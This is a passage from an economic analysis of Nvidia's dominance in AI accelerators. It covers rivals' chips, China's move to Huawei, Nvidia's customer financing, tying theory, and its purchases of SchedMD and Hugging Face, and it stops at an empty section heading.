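Supporting three kinds of chip takes continuing engineering work. In August 2025 a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Around the same time, a change to Anthropic's code exposed a fault in Google's XLA compiler that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic needed weeks to find and fix the problems. The compiler fault could not have affected Anthropic's Nvidia servers, but a company that uses only one kind of chip has fewer such faults to look for.

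Anthropic can run its main product on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it isn't locked in to CUDA. It still chose to use more Nvidia chips. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia systems from Microsoft's cloud, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic probably wanted more computing than Google and Amazon could supply, although Nvidia's investment may also have influenced the decision. Google and Amazon had already invested in Anthropic, so none of its suppliers competed on price alone.

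### The AMD agreements

AMD's largest contracts are with OpenAI and Meta, for up to six gigawatts each.

| Agreement | Main use | Equity terms | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | Running models | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | First gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Meta and AMD, February 2026 | Running models | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | First gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |

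AMD has told investors that each gigawatt will bring it "double-digit billions" of dollars. Its whole data-centre business, including server CPUs, had revenue of $8.5 billion in the quarter to September 2026, so it can't have delivered a full gigawatt of its new chips by then. At least eleven of the twelve gigawatts were still to come.

Together the two customers could receive shares equal to about a fifth of AMD's existing stock. They earn the shares in stages, as they buy more chips and AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a price of $600. At about $165, the price just before the OpenAI announcement, OpenAI's 160 million shares would have been worth $26 billion, or $4.4 billion per gigawatt. If AMD charges $20 billion per gigawatt, that is a 22% discount. The real discount could be much larger or smaller, depending on AMD's share price when OpenAI earns the shares.

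AMD's shares rose almost a quarter on the day of the announcement, adding about $60 billion to the company's market value. Investors evidently thought winning OpenAI as a customer was worth more than the shares AMD had promised to give away. A large customer's engineers report bugs and write kernels, which improves AMD's software for everyone else. Having such a customer also makes other buyers more confident that AMD will still be competing in a few years.

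Meta's earlier purchases are better evidence of what a large buyer can do with AMD's chips, because Meta put the chips to use. The market researcher Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024, along with 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. That year AMD announced that Meta was using only the MI300X to answer requests to Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. The model's parameters took up 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. They fit in the memory of a server with eight MI300X chips, which had about 1,500 gigabytes, but not in that of a server with eight H100s, which had 640.

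Meta therefore moved a job for which AMD's hardware had a clear advantage, but kept training its models on Nvidia's chips. Running a finished model is easier to move than training one, because it uses fewer kernels and a fault in one server doesn't ruin weeks of work on thousands of others. OpenAI and Meta also plan to use their new AMD chips mainly for running models.

### China's forced switch

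Chinese companies had much less choice. In October 2022 the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and the US government restricted those in 2023 and April 2025. It allowed some sales again in the summer of 2025, but Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the chips. In September the regulators told the largest internet companies to stop ordering one Nvidia model. Huang said the next month that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

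The main domestic replacement is Huawei's Ascend family of accelerators. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, which includes a compiler, a driver, kernel libraries and a communication library. A plug-in connects it to PyTorch, so a developer can select an Ascend chip with the device name "npu". Custom kernels are harder to move to Ascend than to AMD's GPUs, because replacing the CUDA names in a program isn't enough. Ascend chips have separate units for matrices and for simpler arithmetic, and a programmer using Huawei's kernel language has to manage how data is copied into and out of them. Huawei began making CANN open source in 2025, and it designed its newer Ascend 950 to accept GPU-style threads as well, which should make porting easier.

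DeepSeek had the most public difficulties. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, officials encouraged it to train the next one on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported that August that training runs kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers in DeepSeek's offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the model. It missed its planned May 2025 launch. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weak software, but preparing the data had also taken longer than planned, so Huawei's part in the delay is uncertain.

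DeepSeek later had more success running its models on Ascend. Huawei's systems supported V4 from the day of its release in April 2026, and DeepSeek had tested one of its main techniques for hiding communication delays on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek still had too little computing capacity to offer the larger version of V4 widely, and expected to cut its price once Huawei delivered more Ascend 950 systems.

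Other developers have completed training on Huawei's chips:

- iFlytek, a speech and language company under US sanctions since 2019, found that Huawei's chips at first trained its reasoning model at about 20% of the efficiency of Nvidia's. After several months of joint work with Huawei, it reported almost 80%.
- Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported using 30% of their peak computing speed. Meta had reached about 40% with Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, but that model had a simpler structure and was easier to run efficiently.
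- Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, released GLM-Image in January 2026 and said that it had done all of the training on Ascend chips.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system combines 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the system had about 1.7 times the peak computing speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack but drew 3.9 times as much power. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. The Financial Times reported a price of about $8 million, against $3 million for Nvidia's rack, so Huawei's system costs roughly 60% more per unit of peak computing speed.

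These figures reflect both the move away from CUDA and worse hardware. US controls also keep Huawei from using TSMC's best factories and restrict its supply of fast memory, so a Chinese company that leaves Nvidia gets a slower chip as well as unfamiliar software. A company elsewhere can move to TPUs or AMD's chips without that hardware handicap, so China's experience is closer to an upper limit on the cost of switching.

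Most Chinese companies couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips at any legal price, so their choices don't show what they would buy at a given price. They had to switch, whatever the cost, or do without. Many would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips, since regulators would have had no reason to forbid purchases that companies didn't want to make. Some developers had also chosen Huawei before the export controls. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on a mixture of Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia chips in 2021, when it could still buy either.

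### Three different market shares

Nvidia's share of the accelerator market depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | Nvidia's share | Chips for the maker's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD, autumn 2026 | 93% | Left out |
| Computing power of chips delivered by the end of 2025 | A little over 60% | Included |
| Number of chips added in 2024 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | About 18% | Included |

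The revenue figure overstates Nvidia's position. Google records no sale when it puts a TPU in its own data centre, so the figure leaves out most of Nvidia's strongest competition. It also includes AMD's CPUs and Nvidia's networking equipment.

By contrast, the share of chips, calculated from Omdia's estimates, overstates the role of in-house chips. Google and Meta each installed about 1.5 million chips of their own in 2024 and Amazon about 1.3 million, while the four companies together bought only about 1.1 million Nvidia Hopper GPUs. But many of the in-house chips were small, and Meta used most of its own to rank posts and advertisements, not to train language models.

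Computing power is the best of these measures because it gives large chips more weight than small ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total delivered at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same peak computing speed. Google's and Amazon's chips make up most of the non-Nvidia share.

These numbers are estimates. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's and AMD's volumes from their revenue, since neither publishes complete sales by model, and it leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips. Peak speed also doesn't measure how well the software uses each chip. If Nvidia's customers get more useful work out of the same peak speed, as many of the speed tests suggest, Nvidia's share of the work is above 60%.

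Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have the lowest switching costs per chip. If their share keeps growing, lock-in should affect Nvidia's average price less and less.

### Who buys from Nvidia

Nvidia's own sales show no such shift towards hyperscalers. The July 2026 figures below come from S&P Global (2026), and the earlier rows are calculated from them using Nvidia's reported growth rates.

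| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers | Other data-centre customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.1 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Hyperscalers' share fell slightly in the year to July. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, noted that smaller customers accounted for most of the July quarter's growth, and asked whether TPUs, Trainium and Meta's chips would eventually slow the hyperscalers' purchases. Those purchases showed no sign of slowing in the following quarter, when hyperscalers spent $11.4 billion (23%) more than in the July quarter and accounted for about three-fifths of the growth.

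Huang has called the other half of the business "invisible to everybody". According to SiliconANGLE, he explained that these customers don't design chips and need someone to build them an entire platform. Lock-in should affect these buyers most, but they include large AI clouds as well as small companies. One of those clouds, CoreWeave, had contracts in 2025 worth about $22 billion with OpenAI and $14 billion with Meta. When Meta rents Nvidia GPUs from CoreWeave, Nvidia records the sale of those GPUs outside its hyperscaler category, even though Meta has its own chips.

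The split therefore can't show directly whether small buyers depend more on CUDA. That would require data on the prices Nvidia charges buyers such as hospitals and start-ups and how much it sells to them, separate from the figures for the cloud companies that serve them.

### Availability, resale and cloud customers

Supply is the simplest reason for a large buyer to stay with Nvidia. Nvidia's rivals use much the same memory suppliers and many of the same TSMC factories, so a buyer can't replace a million Nvidia GPUs even if its software would run on their chips. Shortages affected Nvidia's whole supply chain in August, according to Fortune (2026), but Nvidia had reserved so much capacity that it could still add almost $20 billion of sales in a single quarter, more than twice AMD's total data-centre revenue.

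Buyers may also pay more for a chip that they can resell or rent out later. Suppose an Nvidia GPU costs $30,000 and will sell for $9,000 after four years, while an equally fast rival costs $20,000 and will sell for $3,000. Ignoring interest, resale cuts the difference in cost from $10,000 to $4,000. The used Nvidia chip sells for more because many other companies have programs that run on it. This indirect network effect doesn't depend on lock-in, since it also benefits buyers with no CUDA code of their own.

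Lenders care about resale for the same reason. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and another $7.5 billion in 2024 using its Nvidia GPUs as security. If CoreWeave had failed, its lenders could have sold the GPUs or rented them to many other companies. A lender could do much less with Trainium chips, which Amazon has offered mainly through its own cloud. Nvidia also makes this argument, describing CUDA as the reason its computing is "rentable and financeable". The company has an interest in making that claim, but the loans to CoreWeave support it.

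Demand from a cloud's own customers has a similar effect. The cloud earns nothing from an idle chip, even if a rival sold it cheaply. If the cloud can rent out Nvidia GPUs 90% of the time and a rival's chips only 60% of the time, at the same hourly rate, it earns 50% more revenue from each Nvidia GPU. This gap should shrink as more customers use PyTorch or serving software that runs on several kinds of chips.

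### Nvidia's financing of its customers

Nvidia also invests in its customers, which helps them pay for chips. Its equity holdings in AI start-ups and specialised clouds that buy its chips had reached $101 billion by August 2026, according to Tunguz. In early 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

Nvidia's largest guarantee also supports OpenAI. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Under the terms NVIDIA (2026) announced in August, Nvidia supports the financing of the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on another 3.75, and invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, Nvidia will be the site's only supplier of AI computing.

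The guarantee covers part of the value of the finished buildings, up to $105 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, if OpenAI defaulted or became insolvent, SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant at the same rent, and then for a buyer. Nvidia would pay only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI would have to repay Nvidia. Nvidia describes the guarantee slightly more broadly, as also supporting parts of the lease and power payments.

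Kress added in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October and could owe at most $118 billion.

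Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that the agreement closes OpenAI's largest planned campus to AMD and Broadcom. This exclusivity is valuable because the equipment needs replacing several times during the lease, and NVIDIA expects each generation of systems at the site to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Even if OpenAI's switching costs there are very low, the contract forbids it from switching.

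The guarantee is comparable to a discount. If it lowered the interest rate on $105 billion of borrowing by two percentage points, it would save $2.1 billion a year, or $10.5 billion over a five-year generation of equipment. That is equivalent to cutting Nvidia's price by 5% to 7%. Nvidia would still receive its full price, so its gross margin might not reflect the concession.

Critics worry that such support creates artificial demand. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) described this concern when Nvidia settled on a smaller guarantee than the $250 billion under discussion. Nvidia replies that OpenAI will pay the lease itself, but this only partly answers the concern because some of OpenAI's money comes from investors, including Nvidia. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* says the two companies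 have also reportedly discussed financing up to $350 billion of chip purchases.

The Ohio guarantee can't explain Nvidia's current sales, however, because the first data centres there open in 2028. Equity investments and payment terms are more relevant to 2026. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45. Kress attributed the increase to longer terms on large agreements with financially strong companies. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra 15 days is worth only about 0.2% of the price.

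Nvidia's rivals also invest in companies that agree to use their chips. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. When Nvidia and its rivals both offer money along with their chips, a signed contract is weaker evidence of which chip the buyer would choose on price and performance.

### Have rivals lowered Nvidia's prices?

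Nvidia's accounts show no general price cut. Its gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, while its data-centre revenue more than doubled. In November it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, Kerravala reports, despite the capacity its customers had ordered from rivals. So far, TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips seem mostly to have met demand that Nvidia couldn't supply.

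Private discounts could still exist. If a customer that supplied a tenth of Nvidia's revenue received 20% off, Nvidia's margin would fall by only half a percentage point. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to use TPUs, even though it had not installed any. It thought Nvidia was giving the discount by investing in OpenAI, which avoided a visible cut in prices and margins.

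That estimate is probably too high. It dates from when Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but Nvidia eventually invested $30 billion, about 5% of the $600 billion in sales it hopes to make to OpenAI by 2030. Nvidia also receives shares for its money, so the investment is a discount only to the extent that Nvidia pays more than the shares are worth, whereas AMD is giving its own shares away almost free. Still, raising $30 billion from a supplier may be easier than raising it elsewhere, and OpenAI's ability to switch suppliers could be one reason Nvidia offered it.

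Nvidia's prices might also have risen further without its rivals. Other companies' chips supply almost 40% of the world's AI computing power. If that capacity vanished and buyers' total spending stayed the same, the price of each remaining unit would rise by about two-thirds. The real effect is likely to be far smaller while wafers and memory are scarce, because Nvidia could replace much of the lost capacity by buying the wafers and memory that TSMC and the memory makers now supply for TPUs and Trainium. Rivals should put more pressure on Nvidia once factories can supply everyone.

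## Whether chip dominance extends to higher software layers

The software layers above CUDA and its libraries divide a data centre's chips among its users, run finished models and distribute those models. Nvidia has products in all of these layers, and in September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing AI models. Many people use this software but few pay Nvidia for it, so it has so far looked more like a way to sell chips than a second business.

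### Four layers above CUDA

Most AI data centres have many users and too few chips, so a job scheduler decides whose program runs next. If a researcher asks for 64 GPUs for twelve hours, the scheduler queues the request until 64 are free, picks ones close together in the network and starts the program. Serving software such as vLLM runs finished models. Distribution sites store models for other people to find and download. The models themselves are the top layer.

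| Layer | Nvidia's products | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Slurm, Run:ai | Kubernetes, hyperscalers' in-house schedulers |
| Model serving | TensorRT-LLM, Dynamo, NIM | vLLM, SGLang, AMD's ATOM |
| Model distribution | NGC, and Hugging Face if the purchase goes through | Alibaba's ModelScope, the large clouds' model catalogues |
| Models | Nemotron for language, Cosmos and GR00T for robots | Claude, GPT and Gemini, and open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi |

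Slurm has the best-documented share. NVIDIA reports that more than half of the top 100 supercomputers in the public TOP500 ranking use it. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Meta and Mistral also use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training, while OpenAI uses a method based on Google's technology. The main alternative is Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google's engineers first designed for websites and other continuously running services. According to Techzine, Slurm gives finer control over where each task runs, and Kubernetes often needs extensions to match it.

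Comparable figures for serving software are hard to find. SemiAnalysis often ran vLLM or SGLang on Nvidia GPUs in its tests, so Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM has at least not displaced these free rivals.

*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia is the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models. That is less than 0.02% of the total, but most of the other models are small or little used, so the count is almost useless for estimating Nvidia's share of use.

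### Wide use without the power to charge

A company can supply software to most of a market and still be unable to charge for it. Slurm is free under the GPL, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If Nvidia demanded a fee for new versions, users could keep the last free one or maintain their own copy. NVIDIA's *Slurm* page lists only support, training and consulting as paid services. Amazon includes Slurm in one of its cloud services (AWS, 2026) and owes Nvidia no licence fee.

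SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, had about 40 employees when Nvidia bought it, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Acquires SchedMD, Steward of Slurm, to Broaden Its AI Stack*. It also had hundreds of support customers. If 500 of them each paid $100,000 a year, a generous guess, they would bring in $50 million, or about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue.

Hugging Face has also attracted many users but earns little from each. Its revenue is about $150 million a year, or roughly $8 per user. Even if all of it came from the 200,000 companies on the site, they would be paying an average of only $750 a year each.

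### Why a monopolist may profit only once

Economists associated with the University of Chicago disputed the idea that a company with a powerful position in one market, such as chips, would want the same in another, such as software. They were writing about tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also buy another.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Cards cost a cent each on the open market, so the only computer maker can charge 90 cents for the second. If it instead forced the customer to buy cards from it at 10 cents each, the cards would use up the whole dollar and it would have to supply the computer time for free. After paying 10 cents for the cards, it would still make 90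 cents.

The same reasoning applies to a GPU and the software that runs on it. Nvidia should welcome good, cheap software from other companies, because the less customers spend on software, the more they can pay for the chip.

A monopolist may even want to supply the complement itself and give it away. Chen and Nalebuff (2006), in *One-Way Essential Complements*, study a main product that is useful alone and a complement that is useless without it. In their model neither product costs anything to make. Buyers' values for the main product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their values for the complement between 0 and λ. If the complement is free and λ is no more than two-thirds, the best price for the main product is

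*p* = ½ + λ/4

and the profit is *p*². Without the complement, the price would be 0.50 and the profit 0.25. With a free complement and λ at 0.2, the price rises to 0.55 and the profit to about 0.30, an increase of 21%. A company that owned both products would still choose to give the complement away, as long as it was worth much less than the main product.

In this model, the monopolist either buys the company that makes the complement or writes a competing version, whichever is cheaper. Nvidia could copy Slurm's code for free and already runs a download site, but neither gives it SchedMD's engineers or Hugging Face's 18 million users.

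### When controlling a complement protects the core product

Whinston showed that the Chicago argument depends on the monopolist's product being essential, meaning that nobody can use the complement without it. If the complement also works with an inferior rival to the main product, or has a separate use, tying can be profitable. Tying takes sales from other makers of the complement, which may have to close if they have large fixed costs. Customers of the inferior rival then lose a complement they needed.

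Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, added the threat of future entry as a motive for tying. A company that makes a better complement may later enter the core market, because it would earn more from its complement by selling both products. The monopolist can prevent this by tying early, even if the tie loses money at first.

Suppose a customer buys one Nvidia chip now and another in two years, and each costs Nvidia $8,000 to make. With Nvidia's software, a chip is worth $30,000 to the customer. Another company gives away better software that raises the chip's value to $32,000, because the company wants to build up users for a chip it may launch later. If it launches that chip, competition will force Nvidia's price down to $20,000. If Nvidia blocks the software today, the other company will give up on both the software and the chip.

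| Nvidia's choice | Profit now | Profit in two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the software, and the rival launches a chip | $24,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Allow the software, and the rival launches nothing | $24,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| Block the software | $22,000 | $22,000 | $44,000 |

Blocking leaves Nvidia $4,000 worse off if the rival was never going to launch a chip and $8,000 better off if the rival was. If we ignore interest, blocking is profitable when the chance of a launch is more than one in three. The customer gets worse software and loses the chance of a much cheaper chip.

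Microsoft's treatment of web browsers is the standard case. In the 1990s Netscape sold a browser that ran on many operating systems. If developers had started writing programs for the browser, users would have had less need for Windows. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and built it into Windows. Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, argue that protecting Windows can explain this decision, but not Microsoft's bundling of ordinary applications, which could never have replaced an operating system. They suggest that Microsoft bundled those to profit from later upgrades, since customers with high switching costs tend to buy upgrades from the company that sold them the first version.

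Chen and Nalebuff interpret the free browser differently. In their model, giving it away maximises Microsoft's profit from Windows, and Microsoft would have no reason to charge for it even after Netscape was gone. A zero price is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Network effects can make tying profitable without driving any competitor out of business. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) starts from the fact that some customers value a monopolist's main product at far more than its price, so they will accept an inferior tied product to keep getting it. Their use of the tied product makes it more useful to others, who then choose it too. When the two products are complements, this works only if the monopolist's main product has an inferior rival.

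### How well the theory fits Nvidia

Some of the conditions for profitable tying hold. Schedulers and model sites also work with rival accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon, so Nvidia's chips aren't essential in Whinston's sense. Software has large fixed costs. Hugging Face also has a strong network effect, because its users attract developers who publish models there, and those models attract more users.

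Other conditions match Nvidia's situation poorly. Taking users away from vLLM wouldn't bankrupt it, because it is an open-source project that other chip makers have good reason to support. Rivals have already entered the chip market, so Nvidia could slow them down but no longer keep them out. Nvidia also isn't currently tying these products to its chips, since people can use Slurm and Hugging Face without buying anything from Nvidia.

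Nvidia could more plausibly adopt a milder strategy, keeping the software open to everyone but making it work sooner or faster on its own chips. In the earlier price formula, that would raise θ, the number of rival chips needed to do the work of one Nvidia chip. Nvidia would not be tying one product to another, and a court would find the practice hard to distinguish from good engineering.

### SchedMD and the Slurm scheduler

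Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025 for an undisclosed price and promised to keep Slurm open-source and "vendor-neutral", meaning it should work equally well with other companies' hardware. The purchase gave Nvidia the engineers who know Slurm best and control over which features they write first.

Five people in AI and supercomputing told Cherney and Nellis that they feared Nvidia would subtly favour itself, for example by writing updates for its own chips first. The AI industry sources pointed to Bright Computing, a cluster-management software maker that Nvidia acquired in 2022. They said Nvidia had optimised Bright's software for Nvidia chips, so it ran worse on other chips without extra effort. Nvidia denied this, saying the software supports nearly any cluster. One engineer proposed comparing how quickly Slurm supports AMD's new chips with how quickly it supports Nvidia's own technologies,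 such as InfiniBand.

Bias toward Nvidia's hardware might show up mainly in new features. In The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD*, supercomputing consultant Hamza Mian said he hoped Nvidia would add functions that Slurm lacks, such as pausing jobs and moving them to other machines, but he wouldn't be surprised if they worked only on Nvidia's GPUs. He also thought some large users were already prepared to fork the code.

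Senator Elizabeth Warren raised similar concerns in an April 2026 letter to the US energy and defence secretaries, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Nvidia still publishes Slurm's code, and McMullan (2026), one of its engineers, announced a new free version in August, so Warren was wrong to suggest that the purchase had made free software proprietary. Her point about expertise is stronger, because a government laboratory that can copy Slurm's code in minutes could still need years to train people who understand it as well as SchedMD's staff do. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, planned to buy Slurm support directly from SchedMD, and an Air Force squadron had found that no other company could provide the support it needed.

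The evidence since the purchase is mildly reassuring. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026), presented in April, lists planned improvements for Slingshot, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise network that competes with InfiniBand, and trial support for NVLink. AMD's *Release Notes* (2026) show that AMD uses Slurm to start jobs on its own MI355X and MI325X clusters. But Nvidia has owned SchedMD for only a year, and the engineers may have planned the Slingshot work before the sale.

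Slurm's design also limits the harm a delay could do. Slurm treats a GPU as a generic resource that an administrator can describe in a configuration file, so a cluster can usually schedule jobs on a new AMD chip before Slurm can detect that chip automatically.

### Nvidia's open models

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open language model, when it announced the SchedMD purchase. TechInformed described the two moves as widening Nvidia's control over "two choke points": how companies schedule their GPUs and which models they use. But Nemotron is a weak choke point because it has many open competitors, and anyone can download it and run it on other companies' hardware.

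Fortune (2026) puts Nvidia's investment in its open models, which it gives away, at tens of billions of dollars. The figure probably includes future commitments, because Nvidia's entire research budget for fiscal 2026 was $18.5 billion.

One explanation is that cheaper models increase demand for chips. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), says Nvidia wants to "commoditize other layers" of AI, which means making them so competitive that their sellers earn little. For example, a company might pay a closed-model developer $100 for work that requires $40 of computing. If a free model can do the same work with the same computing, competing hosts might charge $50. A customer who then buys twice as much still spends $100, but $80 of it goes to computing.

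Open models could also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of its revenue. Unlike several of those seven, a hospital or carmaker that runs an open model is unlikely to design its own chips.

This strategy carries some risk for Nvidia because its models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy or rent huge numbers of its GPUs, just as DGX Cloud competed with the hyperscalers. Nemotron is not good enough to threaten their best products, which may be why neither company has said much publicly about the competition.

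An open model can still favour its maker's hardware. Nvidia designed the larger Nemotron 3 models around NVFP4, its own 4-bit number format, which Blackwell GPUs can process directly. Users of other chips may have to convert the model to another format and check that its answers are still accurate.

### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

Developers use Hugging Face to publish, compare and download models, much as programmers use GitHub for code. The company also maintains Transformers, a free library containing the code for thousands of models, and sells hosting to customers who don't want to run models themselves.

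Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The first six digits, 129303, are the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji the company is named after. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Investors including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon valued the company at $4.5 billion in a 2023 funding round.

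The Financial Times has reported that Hugging Face rejected a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because its founders wanted to stay independent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, didn't confirm this, according to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). He said the company had turned down many acquisition offers but became convinced over the summer that Nvidia would be the right owner. He hopes Nvidia's backing will help Hugging Face reach 100 million users within a few years.

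According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Delangue also told reporters that companies that sell access to closed models now hold most of the power in AI, and that a stronger open platform would spread it more widely. This is a reasonable point about models, but it doesn't address the concentration of power in chips, where Nvidia dominates.

In his announcement, Huang emphasised what Nvidia could add to the platform, including better reliability, safety and model testing. He promised that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, and that the site would continue to support several clouds and kinds of accelerator. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the company had an incentive to keep this promise because developers would use the site only if they trusted it.

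The promise rules out a tie, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Nvidia could keep it and still make its own GPUs the default for hosting, or test new models on them first. Jon Peddie Research argues that Nvidia doesn't need exclusivity, only a route from finding a model to running it that is so easy that few people look for another.

Eric Hartford, who created an open model called Dolphin, told Forlini that the Transformers library acts as a gatekeeper for new models, and that Nvidia's ownership would give the library's maintainers a reason to disfavour rival chips. Serving programs often rely on Transformers' description of a new model, so a delay there could affect many users. If a model is competitive for six months before a better one replaces it, owners of AMD's chips would lose a sixth of that time if support came a month late. But Transformers is open source, so AMD can contribute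 its own code or support a fork.

Nvidia will also get information that its rivals don't have. Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra told Axios that the company would see which models and designs were becoming popular weeks before they made the news. Nvidia could tune its kernels for them before AMD knew they mattered. Outsiders would find this advantage hard to detect, and a promise to keep the site open would not remove it.

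Users could leave Hugging Face if Nvidia favoured itself too openly. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* thinks rivals might invest more in independent model sites. It would be hard to persuade millions of people to move together, even though the files would be easy to copy. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point.

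### A new business or support for chip sales

Nvidia could try to recover the purchase price from Hugging Face's customers or from additional chip sales. To earn 10% a year on $12.93 billion, it needs about $1.3 billion in additional annual profit.

| Source of the $1.3 billion | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face with its current 18 million users | Profit of $72 per user, compared with revenue of $8 today |
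| Hugging Face with 100 million users | Profit of $13 per user |
| More chip sales | An increase of $1.7 billion, or about 0.4% of Nvidia's current revenue |

The last row assumes that Nvidia earns its usual gross margin on the extra sales and has no other extra costs. An effect that small would not be visible in Nvidia's accounts, so the company may never know whether the purchase paid off. But the small size of the effect explains how a company as large as Nvidia could justify a price that would make little sense for most other buyers.

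Some evidence supports the idea of a new business. Hugging Face already sells hosting, and Fortune describes the acquisition as a return to cloud computing for Nvidia. A much larger platform could help Nvidia sell more hosting and licences for its business software. But Nvidia has retreated from DGX Cloud, and its software sales were only about 1% of revenue when it last disclosed them. Jason Andersen, an analyst quoted by Fierce Network, wondered how Nvidia would build a business on other people's models and data.

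Nvidia's behaviour fits better with the aim of supporting chip sales. The company has kept Slurm free, gives away its models, and has promised to keep Hugging Face open. This strategy could be good for customers. As the largest supplier of AI computing power, Nvidia would gain from any general increase in demand for AI, even if it supported rival chips equally well. In that case, better scheduling and cheaper models would benefit AMD's and Google's customers too.

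The same strategy would harm competition if the software improved only on Nvidia's chips, or got worse on others. Nvidia would gain a little from each sale it took from a rival, but would risk losing the trust that makes Slurm and Hugging Face valuable. That risk deters Nvidia while users have good alternatives, but it would be a weaker deterrent if most developers came to depend on Hugging Face for tools they couldn't easily replace.

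### What real extension would look like

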